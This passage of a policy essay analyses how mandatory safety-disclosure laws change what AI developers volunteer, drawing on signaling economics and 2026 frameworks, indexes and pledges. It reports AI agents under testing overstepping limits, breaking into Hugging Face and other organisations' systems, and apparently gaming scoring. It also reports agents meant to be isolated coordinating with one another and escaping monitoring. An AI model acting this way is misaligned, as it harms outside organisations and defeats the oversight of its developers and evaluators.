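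The results of a broader comparison fall between the American and British ones. IZA World of Labor reports that, across reforms in 12 European countries after the Second World War, a change in compulsory schooling added 0.3 to 0.4 years of education for people at the lower end of the distribution and 0.1 years for everyone else. In the simple model, the careful developer moves up by as much as the careless one. In these reforms, everyone else gained only a quarter to a third as much education as people at the lower end, and some of that gain may have had nothing to do with signaling.

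So the ripple is probably real in some places but weaker than the model predicts, likely because most people who stay in school have other reasons for staying. A student who wants to become a doctor will need many more years of education whatever the leaving age is, and a law that keeps others in school until 16 instead of 15 gives her no reason to add another year.

Some AI developers are in the same position. If IBM discloses so much because its business customers demand it, a legal minimum far below its current level gives it little reason to publish more. If a careful developer was already well above the new minimum and careless ones stop at it, readers can still tell them apart, though the gap has narrowed. The schooling studies measure only whether people get more schooling, so they can't show whether employers found it harder to tell applicants apart.

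### Reports that back up other claims

A compulsory report can also make voluntary statements more believable, even from developers that could otherwise make false claims without consequence. Suppose a company's managers forecast a profit of $100 million. Investors can't check the forecast when they hear it. But if an auditor must later confirm the actual profit, and it turns out to be $60 million, investors will know that the managers were wrong or lying. Managers who expect this have a reason to forecast honestly.

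In the model Gigler and Hemmer (1998) present in *On the Frequency, Quality, and Informational Role of Mandatory Financial Reports*, a compulsory report can be valuable even if investors find little new in it, because it lets managers voluntarily disclose more useful information and be believed.

Companies' behavior fits this idea. Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2012), in *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure as complements*, used audit fees to measure how much checking a company pays for. Companies that committed to higher fees issued more frequent, specific, timely and accurate forecasts, which were also more informative to investors. Additional tests suggested that fear of lawsuits did not explain the pattern.

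However, the companies chose how much to spend on their auditors, and an honest management might both pay for thorough checking and issue good forecasts. The study therefore shows that the two go together, but not that a new legal duty to be checked would improve the forecasts.

The comparison with AI is also limited. In a 2010 summary of their work, Ball and colleagues warned against extending the result to other kinds of voluntary disclosure, particularly non-financial ones, because later earnings confirm an earnings forecast more directly than they confirm most other statements. A company reports its profit several times a year, so its forecasts can be checked regularly. But if a developer says its model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, a year without one is weak evidence for the claim, because a fairly dangerous model would probably not cause one in a year either.

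Promises about procedure are easier to confirm. Suppose Birch's framework promises outside testers six weeks with every new model before launch. No law requires this promise, and at present Birch could quietly give them two weeks. If Birch is subject to the Illinois audits that start in 2028, readers will probably find out if it does. The law then creates Spence's condition, because the promise is riskier for a careless developer, who is more likely to be caught breaking it, than for a careful one.

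The same audit gives a careless developer a reason to promise less. This needn't be bad for readers, because they can draw conclusions from a vague framework more safely when a precise one would have been binding. Langberg and Sivaramakrishnan (2008), in *Voluntary disclosures and information production by analysts*, found something similar in a model where analysts use compulsory financial reports to scrutinize managers' voluntary statements. More precise reports can lead managers to make fewer but more precise statements. So if developers make fewer voluntary safety claims after a law passes, that might be an improvement.

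### Making a company say no

A law can leave a step voluntary but require each company to state whether it took the step. Britain's corporate governance code works roughly this way. Listed companies may depart from its provisions, but they must say so and explain why.

To see what such a duty adds, take 100 developers, half of them careful. Suppose 30 careful developers and 10 careless ones bring in outside testers. Some testers work under confidentiality agreements, and some developers don't bother to mention the testing, so only half of each group discloses it. A developer that discloses testing then has a 75% chance of being careful. The other 80 developers include 35 careful ones, so a silent developer has about a 44% chance of being careful, not far below the initial 50%.

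If the law makes every developer say truthfully whether it has tested, 40 say yes, and each of them has a 75% chance of being careful. Each of the 60 that say no has a 33% chance. The reader now knows more about the developers that hadn't tested and about the 20 that had tested without saying so. This removes the uncertainty in Dye's model, much as compulsory posting did for restaurants in Los Angeles.

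The duty also leaves a developer free to choose whether to bring in outside testers, and readers can see what it chose. If the law required outside testing, readers could no longer learn anything about a developer from its use of testers.

California's SB 53 imposes a version of this duty by requiring a large developer's transparency report to summarize "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved" in assessing catastrophic risk. This most naturally means that a developer that used no outside evaluators must say so, because an extent can be zero. On that reading, a report that never mentions them is incomplete, and readers can notice this much more easily than a missing voluntary statement. SB 53 also bans misleading statements, so it is risky for a developer to claim it used outside evaluators when it didn't.

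The wording is much less useful for distinguishing one "yes" answer from another. "Involved" could describe a laboratory that attacked a model for six weeks or a consultant who read a draft of the report one afternoon. The word "extent" calls for some account of the difference, but the statute doesn't specify whether to measure it by hours, staff, access or independence. It also doesn't require disclosure of who paid the evaluators or whether they were free to publish.

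This matters because the duty makes saying no embarrassing, and a careless developer can avoid the embarrassment by hiring the consultant. If all 40 careless developers that had said no hired the consultant, 80 developers would say yes, and only 30 of them (38%) would be careful. The only developers still saying no would be the other 20 careful ones, which saw no need for outsiders or couldn't find suitable ones. Readers who still treated yes as the better answer would be misled.

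That is an extreme case, and developers could not create it if they had to state who tested the model, for how long, with what access and with what freedom to publish, because readers could then recognize minimal testing. The duty also covers only large developers, so a smaller company like Alder can still say nothing and leave readers to guess.

### When compulsory disclosure replaces the voluntary kind

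Companies may also respond to a mandate by volunteering less. Readers might then get the same information from a different document, or lose information that the mandate doesn't replace.

In the United States, listed companies must file a form called an 8-K to report certain major events between their regular financial reports. Many also choose to publish forecasts, known as guidance. Noh, So and Weber (2019), in *Voluntary and mandatory disclosures*, found that companies issued less guidance when they filed more 8-Ks. This relation became stronger after regulators expanded the 8-K requirements in 2004. Before the change, companies tended to file more 8-Ks when their profits fell, but this link weakened afterward. Noh and colleagues take this to mean that companies had started using 8-Ks for general information instead of mostly bad news, which left them with less reason to issue guidance.

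This is the opposite of the simple model's prediction that a higher minimum makes careful developers disclose more. The difference may lie in why companies were disclosing. A company that issues guidance because investors want the facts loses that reason once a compulsory filing provides them. But a company that discloses to look better than a rival still has a reason to do so when both must file.

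*Disclosure Substitution* (Heinle, Samuels and Taylor, 2023) studies what companies disclose voluntarily when they can withhold information from compulsory filings. American regulators let companies redact details from some of these filings if publishing those details would harm their competitive position. American Airlines, for example, removed the prices and delivery details from an aircraft purchase agreement it filed. In the paper's model, managers who withhold information from a compulsory filing are more likely to disclose something voluntarily, and the data are consistent with this. Companies issued forecasts in 50% of the years in which they redacted nothing and in 72% of the few years in which they redacted four or more filings. However, much of that gap reflects differences between companies. Across years at the same company, redaction raises the chance of a forecast by only about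 3 percentage points.

Voluntary disclosure may also be a poor substitute for redacted information. Barth, Landsman and colleagues (2022), in *Does Voluntary Non-earnings Disclosure Substitute for Redacted Proprietary Contract Information?*, suggest that disclosures about earnings may not be specific enough to make up for details removed from contracts, particularly research and license contracts. An AI developer could similarly redact its results on biological weapons and publish a long, friendly article about its safety culture, which would increase the total amount it disclosed but leave readers knowing less about the risk.

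Mandatory disclosure can also replace voluntary disclosure by companies the law doesn't cover. Breuer, Hombach and Mueller, in *When You Talk, I Remain Silent*, found that unregulated companies disclose less when regulated companies have to disclose, and that the drop is larger when investors can learn more about the unregulated companies from the regulated companies' reports. Investors can learn about a whole industry from the companies that must report, so the others gain less by disclosing more. If Birch's report explains how models of a certain kind fail, Alder may decide that its customers already know enough about its own similar model. But a safety report is partly about the developer, and readers can learn little from Birch's record about how careful Alder is. The effect should therefore be weaker for disclosures about a developer's carefulness, the private trait that readers most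 want to know about.

Theory doesn't settle whether mandatory disclosure increases or reduces voluntary disclosure. Einhorn (2005), in *The Nature of the Interaction between Mandatory and Voluntary Disclosures*, showed that a company's willingness to volunteer information depends on several features of the mandatory disclosures. Ishikawa (2015), in *The Relationships between Mandatory and Voluntary Disclosures*, describes Einhorn's result as showing that more companies disclose voluntarily when there is a disclosure rule, because the two kinds of disclosure are complements. The fall in guidance after 2004 shows that this can't be true of every rule.

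The evidence suggests that whether compulsory disclosure replaces voluntary disclosure depends largely on how much the two overlap. The expanded 8-K filings gave investors some of the information that voluntary guidance had given them. An audited profit figure lets investors check an earlier forecast, which makes the forecast more useful. Voluntary disclosure can still be useful when it covers the same subject as a compulsory one. American companies must in effect forecast their annual tax rate when they prepare quarterly accounts, and some also voluntarily forecast the same rate in calls with investors. Chen, Chi and Shevlin, in *A Tale of Two Forecasts*, found that the voluntary forecasts added information to the compulsory ones, and that managers were more likely to give them when the company's taxes were complex.

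The same AI law could discourage some voluntary disclosures and encourage others. A developer required to state that its model stayed below a danger threshold might drop a voluntary paragraph that gave the same conclusion. But the required statement would not replace the scores behind that conclusion, and a developer whose model came close to the threshold for innocent reasons might have a stronger incentive to publish them.

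### Paying to look careful

Signaling uses up resources, and in the simple model it produces nothing besides the signal, so readers may not have reason to want the signal to survive.

With no law and half of developers careful, careless developers end up with 1 and careful ones with 1.5, for an average of 1.25. If nobody could disclose anything, readers would value every developer at 1.5, and no developer would lose anything by disclosing. Careful developers would be no worse off, and careless ones would gain 0.5. If more than half were careful, even the careful developers would prefer a ban on signaling, because being taken for average would leave them with more than the 1.5 they keep after disclosing. A legal minimum of 0.5 reduces the average to 0.875.

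Aghion and Hermalin (1990) made a general version of this argument in *Legal Restrictions on Private Contracts Can Enhance Efficiency*. A borrower who knows her project is good may offer to accept harsh terms if it fails, to show that she doesn't expect it to fail. Other good borrowers then have to offer the same terms or look like bad ones. A law that forbids such terms prevents this signaling and can leave people better off on average, even though lenders know less.

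A well-designed mandate can reduce wasteful disclosure without hiding information from investors. *Essays on mandatory disclosure and enforcement* (2019) shows that companies may disclose more than is good for society when disclosure is costly and investors treat silence as bad news. In its model, the efficient law requires companies to report only unfavorable events.

Suppose one of ten developers has had a serious safeguard failure. Readers would value that developer at 0 and each of the other nine at 4, but they can't tell which is which. Proving the facts costs a developer 0.3. If all ten stay silent, readers value each at 3.6. A developer with a clean record can net 3.7 (4 minus 0.3) by proving it, so all nine do, at a total cost of 2.7. If the law instead makes the developer with the failure report it, the other nine can stay silent and readers will know they are clean. Readers learn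 just as much, at a total cost of 0.3. This works only if the developer with the failure obeys the law and the public sees the report. California keeps individual incident reports confidential, so its developers still have to prove their clean records to the public some other way.

The case for suppressing signals altogether is weaker for AI safety than for loans. In the model, telling careful developers from careless ones only moves rewards from one group to the other. In reality, an official who can tell them apart can inspect the careless ones and perhaps prevent an accident that would have hurt people outside the industry. Without a law, separation in the example costs an average of 0.25 per developer, so it is worthwhile if it prevents more than that much harm per developer. Outside testing can also find faults that the developer then fixes.

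Some signals are more worth suppressing than others. If publishing detailed accounts of how testers defeated a safeguard became the way to look careful, careful developers would feel pressure to reveal more than is safe, and the public would bear the risk. Long reports written mainly to impress are a milder problem. A safety engineer might spend a month polishing a 300-page document instead of testing the model.

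## What AI developers disclose beyond the legal minimum

California's disclosure requirements for large developers took effect on January 1, 2026, which gives about nine months of evidence on what companies publish when disclosure is mandatory. Anthropic and OpenAI have each split their safety commitments between a document written for the law and another they maintain voluntarily. The split makes their voluntary commitments fairly easy to identify, but it also puts them in the document that the company can change most freely.

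### One document for the law and one by choice

In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, but kept the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) it had first released in 2023. Anthropic calls the RSP its "voluntary safety policy", a statement of what it thinks best practice should be even where that exceeds or differs from the law. OpenAI similarly published a Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026. According to OpenAI (2026), its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law.

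OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet "baseline legal requirements". The document's main danger thresholds match those in the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework almost word for word. For example, both documents put a model in the top class for cyber risk if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help.

But the compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers more kinds of risk. The Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The Frontier Governance Framework adds nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation, and more ways people could lose control of a model. OpenAI also wrote it to satisfy the EU's code of practice, which is probably why it covers manipulation,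 since California doesn't require that. OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory.

Anthropic also publishes a compulsory compliance framework and a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that cover different risks. Its transparency page lists cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological threats, and harmful manipulation among the framework's subjects. The RSP's thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research. A reader who dismissed the compulsory framework as paperwork would therefore miss several risks.

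OpenAI's strictest rule about unreleased models is in its voluntary Preparedness Framework. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Frontier Governance Framework bars OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high, but it covers internal use in only some cases, for risks from models that get around oversight.

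The two companies also have different procedures for changing these documents, neither of which gives an outsider a veto. OpenAI's legal staff oversee updates to its compliance framework. The company presents material updates to a committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. It promises to publish those updates, with reasons, within 30 days, which is also California's deadline. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the RSP propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's directors and have no financial stake in it.

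Readers can follow changes to Anthropic's voluntary policy, the RSP, more easily than changes to its compulsory compliance framework. Anthropic (2026) lists every version of the RSP since 2023, with marked-up comparisons for four of them. It has no comparison for version 3.0, the most important revision, but that version was a complete rewrite, so a comparison might not have been much use. Zhu found that the earlier versions of the compliance framework had disappeared from the company's portal.

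Putting more ambitious promises in a separate document probably also lowers a large developer's legal risk, because SB 53 obliges it to follow its published framework. This may be evasion, but if every published promise became a legal duty, companies would probably promise less. Readers would then lose the ambitious document without getting a stronger compulsory one.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI distinguish less clearly between what the law requires them to disclose and what they would disclose anyway. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on April 17, 2026. A commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes its higher security standard but calls its new governance section thin and says that it still relies on internal judgment. A footnote in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* cites Anthropic's announcement of its compliance framework,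 so Google DeepMind knew of the two-document approach.

Meta and xAI both describe thresholds, as California requires, but Meta's commitments are much firmer. In the frameworks compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk. xAI listed thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", and set no conditions for halting development. In its July 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute still found no procedure connecting xAI's thresholds to its deployment decisions. A developer can apparently describe its approach at some length while telling readers little about what it will do.

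### What Anthropic dropped and what it added

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced it on February 24, 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

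Anthropic's remaining commitments to delay depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which it defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop delaying if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
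- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguard where it could do so at similar cost, but it does not necessarily promise to delay. These commitments do not cover the most worrying case, in which a careless rival is close behind. In April, version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate, as a company with no policy would be.

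The person who led the rewrite defended it in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The post says that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing even if other developers didn't, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. Readers had good reason to think so, because Version 3.0 says the previous policy committed the company to keeping risk at acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did.

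Anthropic added a good deal of disclosure in the same revision. The table compares it with California's law.

| Subject | What California requires of a large developer | What RSP 3.0 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | A summary of catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model | A Risk Report every three to six months, with a view of the overall risk and whether the benefits justify it |
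| Models in internal use | Confidential summaries to the state | Public discussion within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significant extra risk |
| Outside review | A statement of how far outsiders took part | A published outside review, in some cases |
| Compliance | No outside audit | A third-party check of the main procedures about once a year |
| Plans | A general description of the developer's approach | Published goals for safety work, which Anthropic grades itself on |

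Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and its redactions would stop readers from judging its conclusions. For other reports, Anthropic promises only to work toward outside review. When a review is required, the reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive a nearly unredacted report and may publish criticism, including of how Anthropic handled the review. Version 3.2 also let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review and approve the choice of reviewer. But Anthropic still decides whether its model counts as highly capable, and it says its published goals are not "hard commitments".

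An observer therefore has to interpret a company that has loosened its promises about conduct while disclosing more. Suppose 100 developers, half of them careful, have all pledged to pause. As competition gets tougher, 25 of the careful developers and 45 of the careless ones drop the pledge. A developer that drops the pledge then has a 25 in 70, or 36%, chance of being careful.

Suppose 15 of those 25 careful developers start publishing risk reports with outside review, but only 9 of the 45 careless ones do. A developer that has dropped the pledge but publishes reports then has a 63% chance (15 in 24) of being careful, higher than the 50% it started with. But careless developers may also publish reports to soften bad news. If 27 of them do, the chance falls back to 36% (15 in 42), and readers can't tell from the decision to publish whether a developer is more likely to be careful.

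The hopeful figures are more plausible if reviewers regularly see sensitive material and publish their views, because a careless company has more to fear from such reviews. They are less plausible while Anthropic can issue most reports without a review. The reports may contain useful facts either way.

The July 2026 index finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause alone, so dropping its pledge did not set Anthropic apart. Observers therefore learn more about such pledges than about which of the four companies is careful. Anthropic says the situation it feared, in which it would pause while less careful rivals moved ahead, had not yet arisen. It therefore dropped the pledge before the pledge had required it to pause, and a promise that a company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome is weak evidence of care. Readers can now expect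 to learn more about the risks of Anthropic's models, but they have less assurance that Anthropic will stop because of those risks.

### Admitting to incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected, contained and announced the attack. The following week, OpenAI said its models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. For the test, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse cyber requests.

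California and the EU legally require developers to report incidents, as Kodama and Chen (2026) explain to laboratory staff in *Frontier AI safety regulations*. But those reports are confidential, and California's narrow definition of an incident may not cover this attack. So none of the AI disclosure laws then in force required OpenAI to tell the public about it.

OpenAI's admission is weaker evidence of care than it would have been if nobody had known about the attack. Suppose being found out later harms a company three times as much as owning up. Any company that puts the chance of discovery above one in three is then better off owning up, whether it is careful or careless. Hugging Face already knew that an AI agent had attacked it and had good reason to find out whose it was. OpenAI may also have had honorable motives, but it would probably have had to say something anyway.

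After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said it had found evidence that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the breaches affected three organizations and dated back to April. OpenAI's disclosure had put the subject in the news, and any developer could expect questions about it. But it had not revealed Anthropic's breaches, which may have been less likely to be discovered than OpenAI's.

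Anthropic also had to look for the breaches. A developer that never examines its old test records can truthfully say that it knows of no breaches, so the search may be better evidence of care than the announcement. As in Dye's model, silence is hard to interpret, because the developer may have had no breaches or may not have checked.

OpenAI went further in August. METR published an investigation of the attack, which described about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. It could hardly have established this without OpenAI's internal records, which no disclosure law entitled it to see. METR had published ideas for this kind of inquiry in a July post that *Embedded Assessments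 for Frontier AI* (2026) cites.

OpenAI's decision to let outsiders examine what the agents did is the strongest of the incident disclosures, even though it also followed exposure. After admitting to the attack, OpenAI could have published only its own account. Instead, it risked findings that it could not predict or easily play down. A careless company would usually have more to fear from such an examination, but it might still agree to one if it thought nobody would believe its own account.

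### Warnings and pauses

OpenAI also warned publicly, before releasing a model called Astra, that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyber risk. It added that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. California's law would have let OpenAI disclose this only to the state. By publishing the warning, OpenAI gave officials a reason to step in, but it also told customers that it had built something extraordinarily capable, which careless developers would be happy to say too.

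The measures that accompanied OpenAI's disclosure took more time and computing than the disclosure itself. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) links the company's work on stronger safeguards to both Astra and the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that new monitoring, now mandatory for the most capable training runs, adds about 20% to the computing needed. It also reports that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

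A company that has stopped some work has given better evidence of concern for safety than one that says it would stop if everyone else did. The July 2026 index describes statements from Anthropic and OpenAI, made within days of each other, that endorsed the option of a slowdown. Neither company offered to go first, and both attached so many conditions that even a careless developer could have made the same statement. OpenAI's pause in August didn't depend on rivals, but it was short, it followed a public embarrassment, and outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's own account of what it paused. A company might also stop training to fix a security problem that threatened the company itself, which would show prudence but not much concern for anyone else.

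### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In it, he committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer but belong to an independent organization. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would match the commitment.

Such evaluators could fill a gap. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found few outside assessments of whether developers follow their own frameworks, partly because little information is public and no standardized external audits exist. The statutes don't yet change this, since outside testing remains mostly voluntary and even the Illinois audits don't have to include observing a model during training.

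Because OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's pledge to host evaluators, readers can't use the pledge to tell the two companies apart. It may still distinguish them from developers that make no such pledge. Anthropic gets some credit for going first, since it could not be sure that anyone would follow, but a pledge places very little burden on a developer until the evaluators arrive. After that, the terms will matter more than the number of companies taking part. A developer that chooses friendly evaluators, limits what they can see and reviews what they write could host them without much risk. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports are a reasonable standard for judging those terms, because they exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company and leave reviewers free to criticize it. If OpenAI and Anthropic adopt different terms and both publish them, readers could again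 tell the two apart.

### Developers after the first months of the law

Developers' grades mostly did not move closer together in the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. One would expect them to if the new laws had made developers indistinguishable. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, so the grades do not cover that summer. In the scores below, an A is 4.

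| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change | Returned the index's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | July only |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | December only |
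| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | Neither time |
| Mistral | Not graded | 0.33 | | Not in July |

The top three companies stayed in the same order, with nearly the same scores. The next five were within 0.2 points of one another in December, but their scores spanned 0.85 points by July. Mistral came last. It is based in the EU, but the EU's law requires little public disclosure about safety.

No law requires companies to answer the survey, so answering is disclosure beyond the legal minimum. Meta answered in July after ignoring the survey in December, and its score rose. xAI answered in December but not in July, and its score fell. Part of each change may be mechanical, because answering earned marks in itself, as it had in December. DeepSeek's score fell by more than xAI's although it answered neither time, so answering the survey can't explain every change in score.

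Grades for information sharing bear more directly on whether the law leaves room for voluntary disclosure. Among the five American companies, Anthropic received a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+, and xAI a D. In December the same five ranged from A− to D−, so the gap has narrowed somewhat, but too little to credit to the law. The category covers voluntary commitments and policy positions as well as documents about models. Companies with similar duties still seem to disclose very different amounts.

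The grades are a less reliable guide to conduct. The panel thought that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial behavior. The panel's membership also changed slightly between editions. The index gained two indicators in the current harms category, on safety incidents and military use, so a drop of a few hundredths of a point is not meaningful.

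### Other reasons to disclose

A developer may disclose more than the law requires for reasons other than care. An incident is the obvious explanation for most of OpenAI's disclosures in July and August. Anthropic's Risk Reports came months earlier, so the incident can't explain them. But Anthropic had another reason to offer something in February, because it was about to tell its supporters that it had withdrawn its best-known promise.

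Public pressure and money could have similar effects. In August 2026, The Business Times wrote about OpenAI's growing revenue "ahead of" a stock-market listing. A company preparing to go public has good reason to disclose bad news early, since investors may sue over risks it hid, and to make its safety work sound impressive. Both motives lead to more disclosure, even if the company doesn't care about anyone other than investors.

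Developers may also disclose more than the law requires because of laws they expect in the future. Incident-reporting duties in New York and Illinois start in January 2027, so a developer that builds the necessary procedures in 2026 may only be starting early. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes governments and companies as shaping each other's approach to frontier AI, with the core of the state laws now inspiring a possible federal bill. Anthropic says in its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that principles behind voluntary standards like its own helped to inform early AI policy. Developers also try to influence these laws directly. A developer may have a commercial reason to volunteer a practice if it hopes the law will later require the same of its rivals, who would then bear the cost too, though a careful developer would also want its rivals to follow good practice.

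These explanations lead to somewhat different predictions. Disclosure that follows an incident should fade as public attention does, and disclosure meant to prepare for a stock market listing should become more cautious once shareholders can sue. A careful developer should keep embedded evaluators even when the evaluators publish something embarrassing and nobody is pressing the developer to keep them. It is too early to observe any of these outcomes.

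There is also no good comparison group to show what developers would have disclosed without the laws. The closest in the index is the three Chinese companies, which California's law may not reach. Between December and July, their average score fell by 0.30, while the average for the five American companies fell by 0.08. The difference of about 0.2 points may not be due to the law, because the Chinese companies work under different rules at home and started with lower scores. Changes in score also varied much more among the American companies than between the two groups. Meta gained 0.22 points and xAI lost 0.52 over the same seven months and under the same California law, so something other than the law must account for most of the difference between them.

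## What a developer's stance on regulation reveals

California law requires Birch to publish its report. But before the law passed, Birch could support the bill, lobby against it or keep quiet, and some laws also let a developer choose how to comply. Readers might learn from these choices some of what they used to learn from the choice to publish.

Supporting a bill is informative if the law would hurt a careless developer more than a careful one. Suppose a law would stop developers from withdrawing their safety reports, and withdrawing is worth 10 to a developer that later wants to. A careful developer thinks there is a 10% chance it will want to, and a careless one thinks there is a 60% chance. The careful developer then expects to lose 1 from the law, and the careless one expects to lose 6. If helping to pass the law earns a developer 3 in goodwill, only the careful one gains by helping.

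However, an endorsement rarely decides whether a bill passes. If it raises the chance of passage by only 2 percentage points, its expected cost is 0.02 for the careful developer and 0.12 for the careless one, so both will endorse the bill for the goodwill. A developer's stance therefore reveals most when its support could change the outcome, and endorsing a bill that is almost certain to pass or fail is close to cheap talk.

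A developer's opposition to a bill can be hard to see. The Future of Life Institute summarized companies' positions up to late 2025 and found no public stance on SB 53 from OpenAI, Meta or xAI. For Google DeepMind, it listed only the opposition of TechNet, an industry group that represents Google. Meta opposed New York's RAISE Act through several affiliated groups. A developer can take credit for the bills it supports and leave a trade association to fight the others, so its silence on a bill doesn't show that it is neutral.

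### Signing the EU Code of Practice

In Europe, a developer's decision whether to sign the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has more legal weight than an endorsement. The AI Act's duties bind every provider of a general-purpose model, but the code is optional. Independent experts wrote it, and it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of models with systemic risk. Providers that sign can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following the code. Those that refuse have the same duties and must demonstrate compliance some other way.

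Signing brings benefits unrelated to how careful a developer is. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The article also reported that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. A careless developer benefits at least as much from lighter scrutiny as a careful one, so Spence's condition may well fail here.

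About 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Kroet (2025). In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. TechInformed noted that the early list included no Chinese developers.

Meta refused to sign any of the EU's AI code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Bloomberg, *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach*, 2025). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025), and TechInformed reported that it criticized the code for "overreach".

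If Kaplan is right that the code demands more than the Act, Meta's refusal to sign is evidence that it didn't want to accept more than the legal minimum. If he is wrong, Meta has mostly chosen to document its compliance differently. His objection therefore makes the refusal look more revealing than a purely procedural objection would, although a careful company might also decline to sign a code that its lawyers found unclear.

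The table compares these choices with the July 2026 safety grades.

| Company | EU Code of Practice | Position on SB 53 in 2025, from Future of Life Institute | July 2026 safety grade (A = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed all | Endorsed it | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Signed all | No public stance | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Google signed all | Industry group opposed it | 2.01 |
| Meta | Refused | No public stance | 1.32 |
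| xAI | Signed safety chapter only | No public stance | 0.65 |
| Mistral | Signed all | Not covered | 0.33 |

Full signatories have both the highest and the lowest grades. xAI signed the chapter on severe risks and scored half as much as Meta, which signed nothing. The index gives some credit for companies' policy positions, which should have made the grades match their signing decisions more closely. Six companies are too few to measure a correlation reliably, but a reader who used signatures to identify careful developers would have made some bad mistakes.

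### Refusing and explaining

The EU's approach resembles the "comply or explain" rule in Britain's corporate governance code, but a British company can depart from a provision for as long as its shareholders accept the explanation. A provider that refuses to sign the EU Code must still comply with the AI Act, and it makes its case to the AI Office in confidence.

British companies explain themselves publicly, one provision at a time, so investors can see exactly what each company rejected. Meta rejected three chapters at once and gave the public a short statement on LinkedIn. Readers can learn a little more from xAI's partial signature, because it shows which subjects the company objected to.

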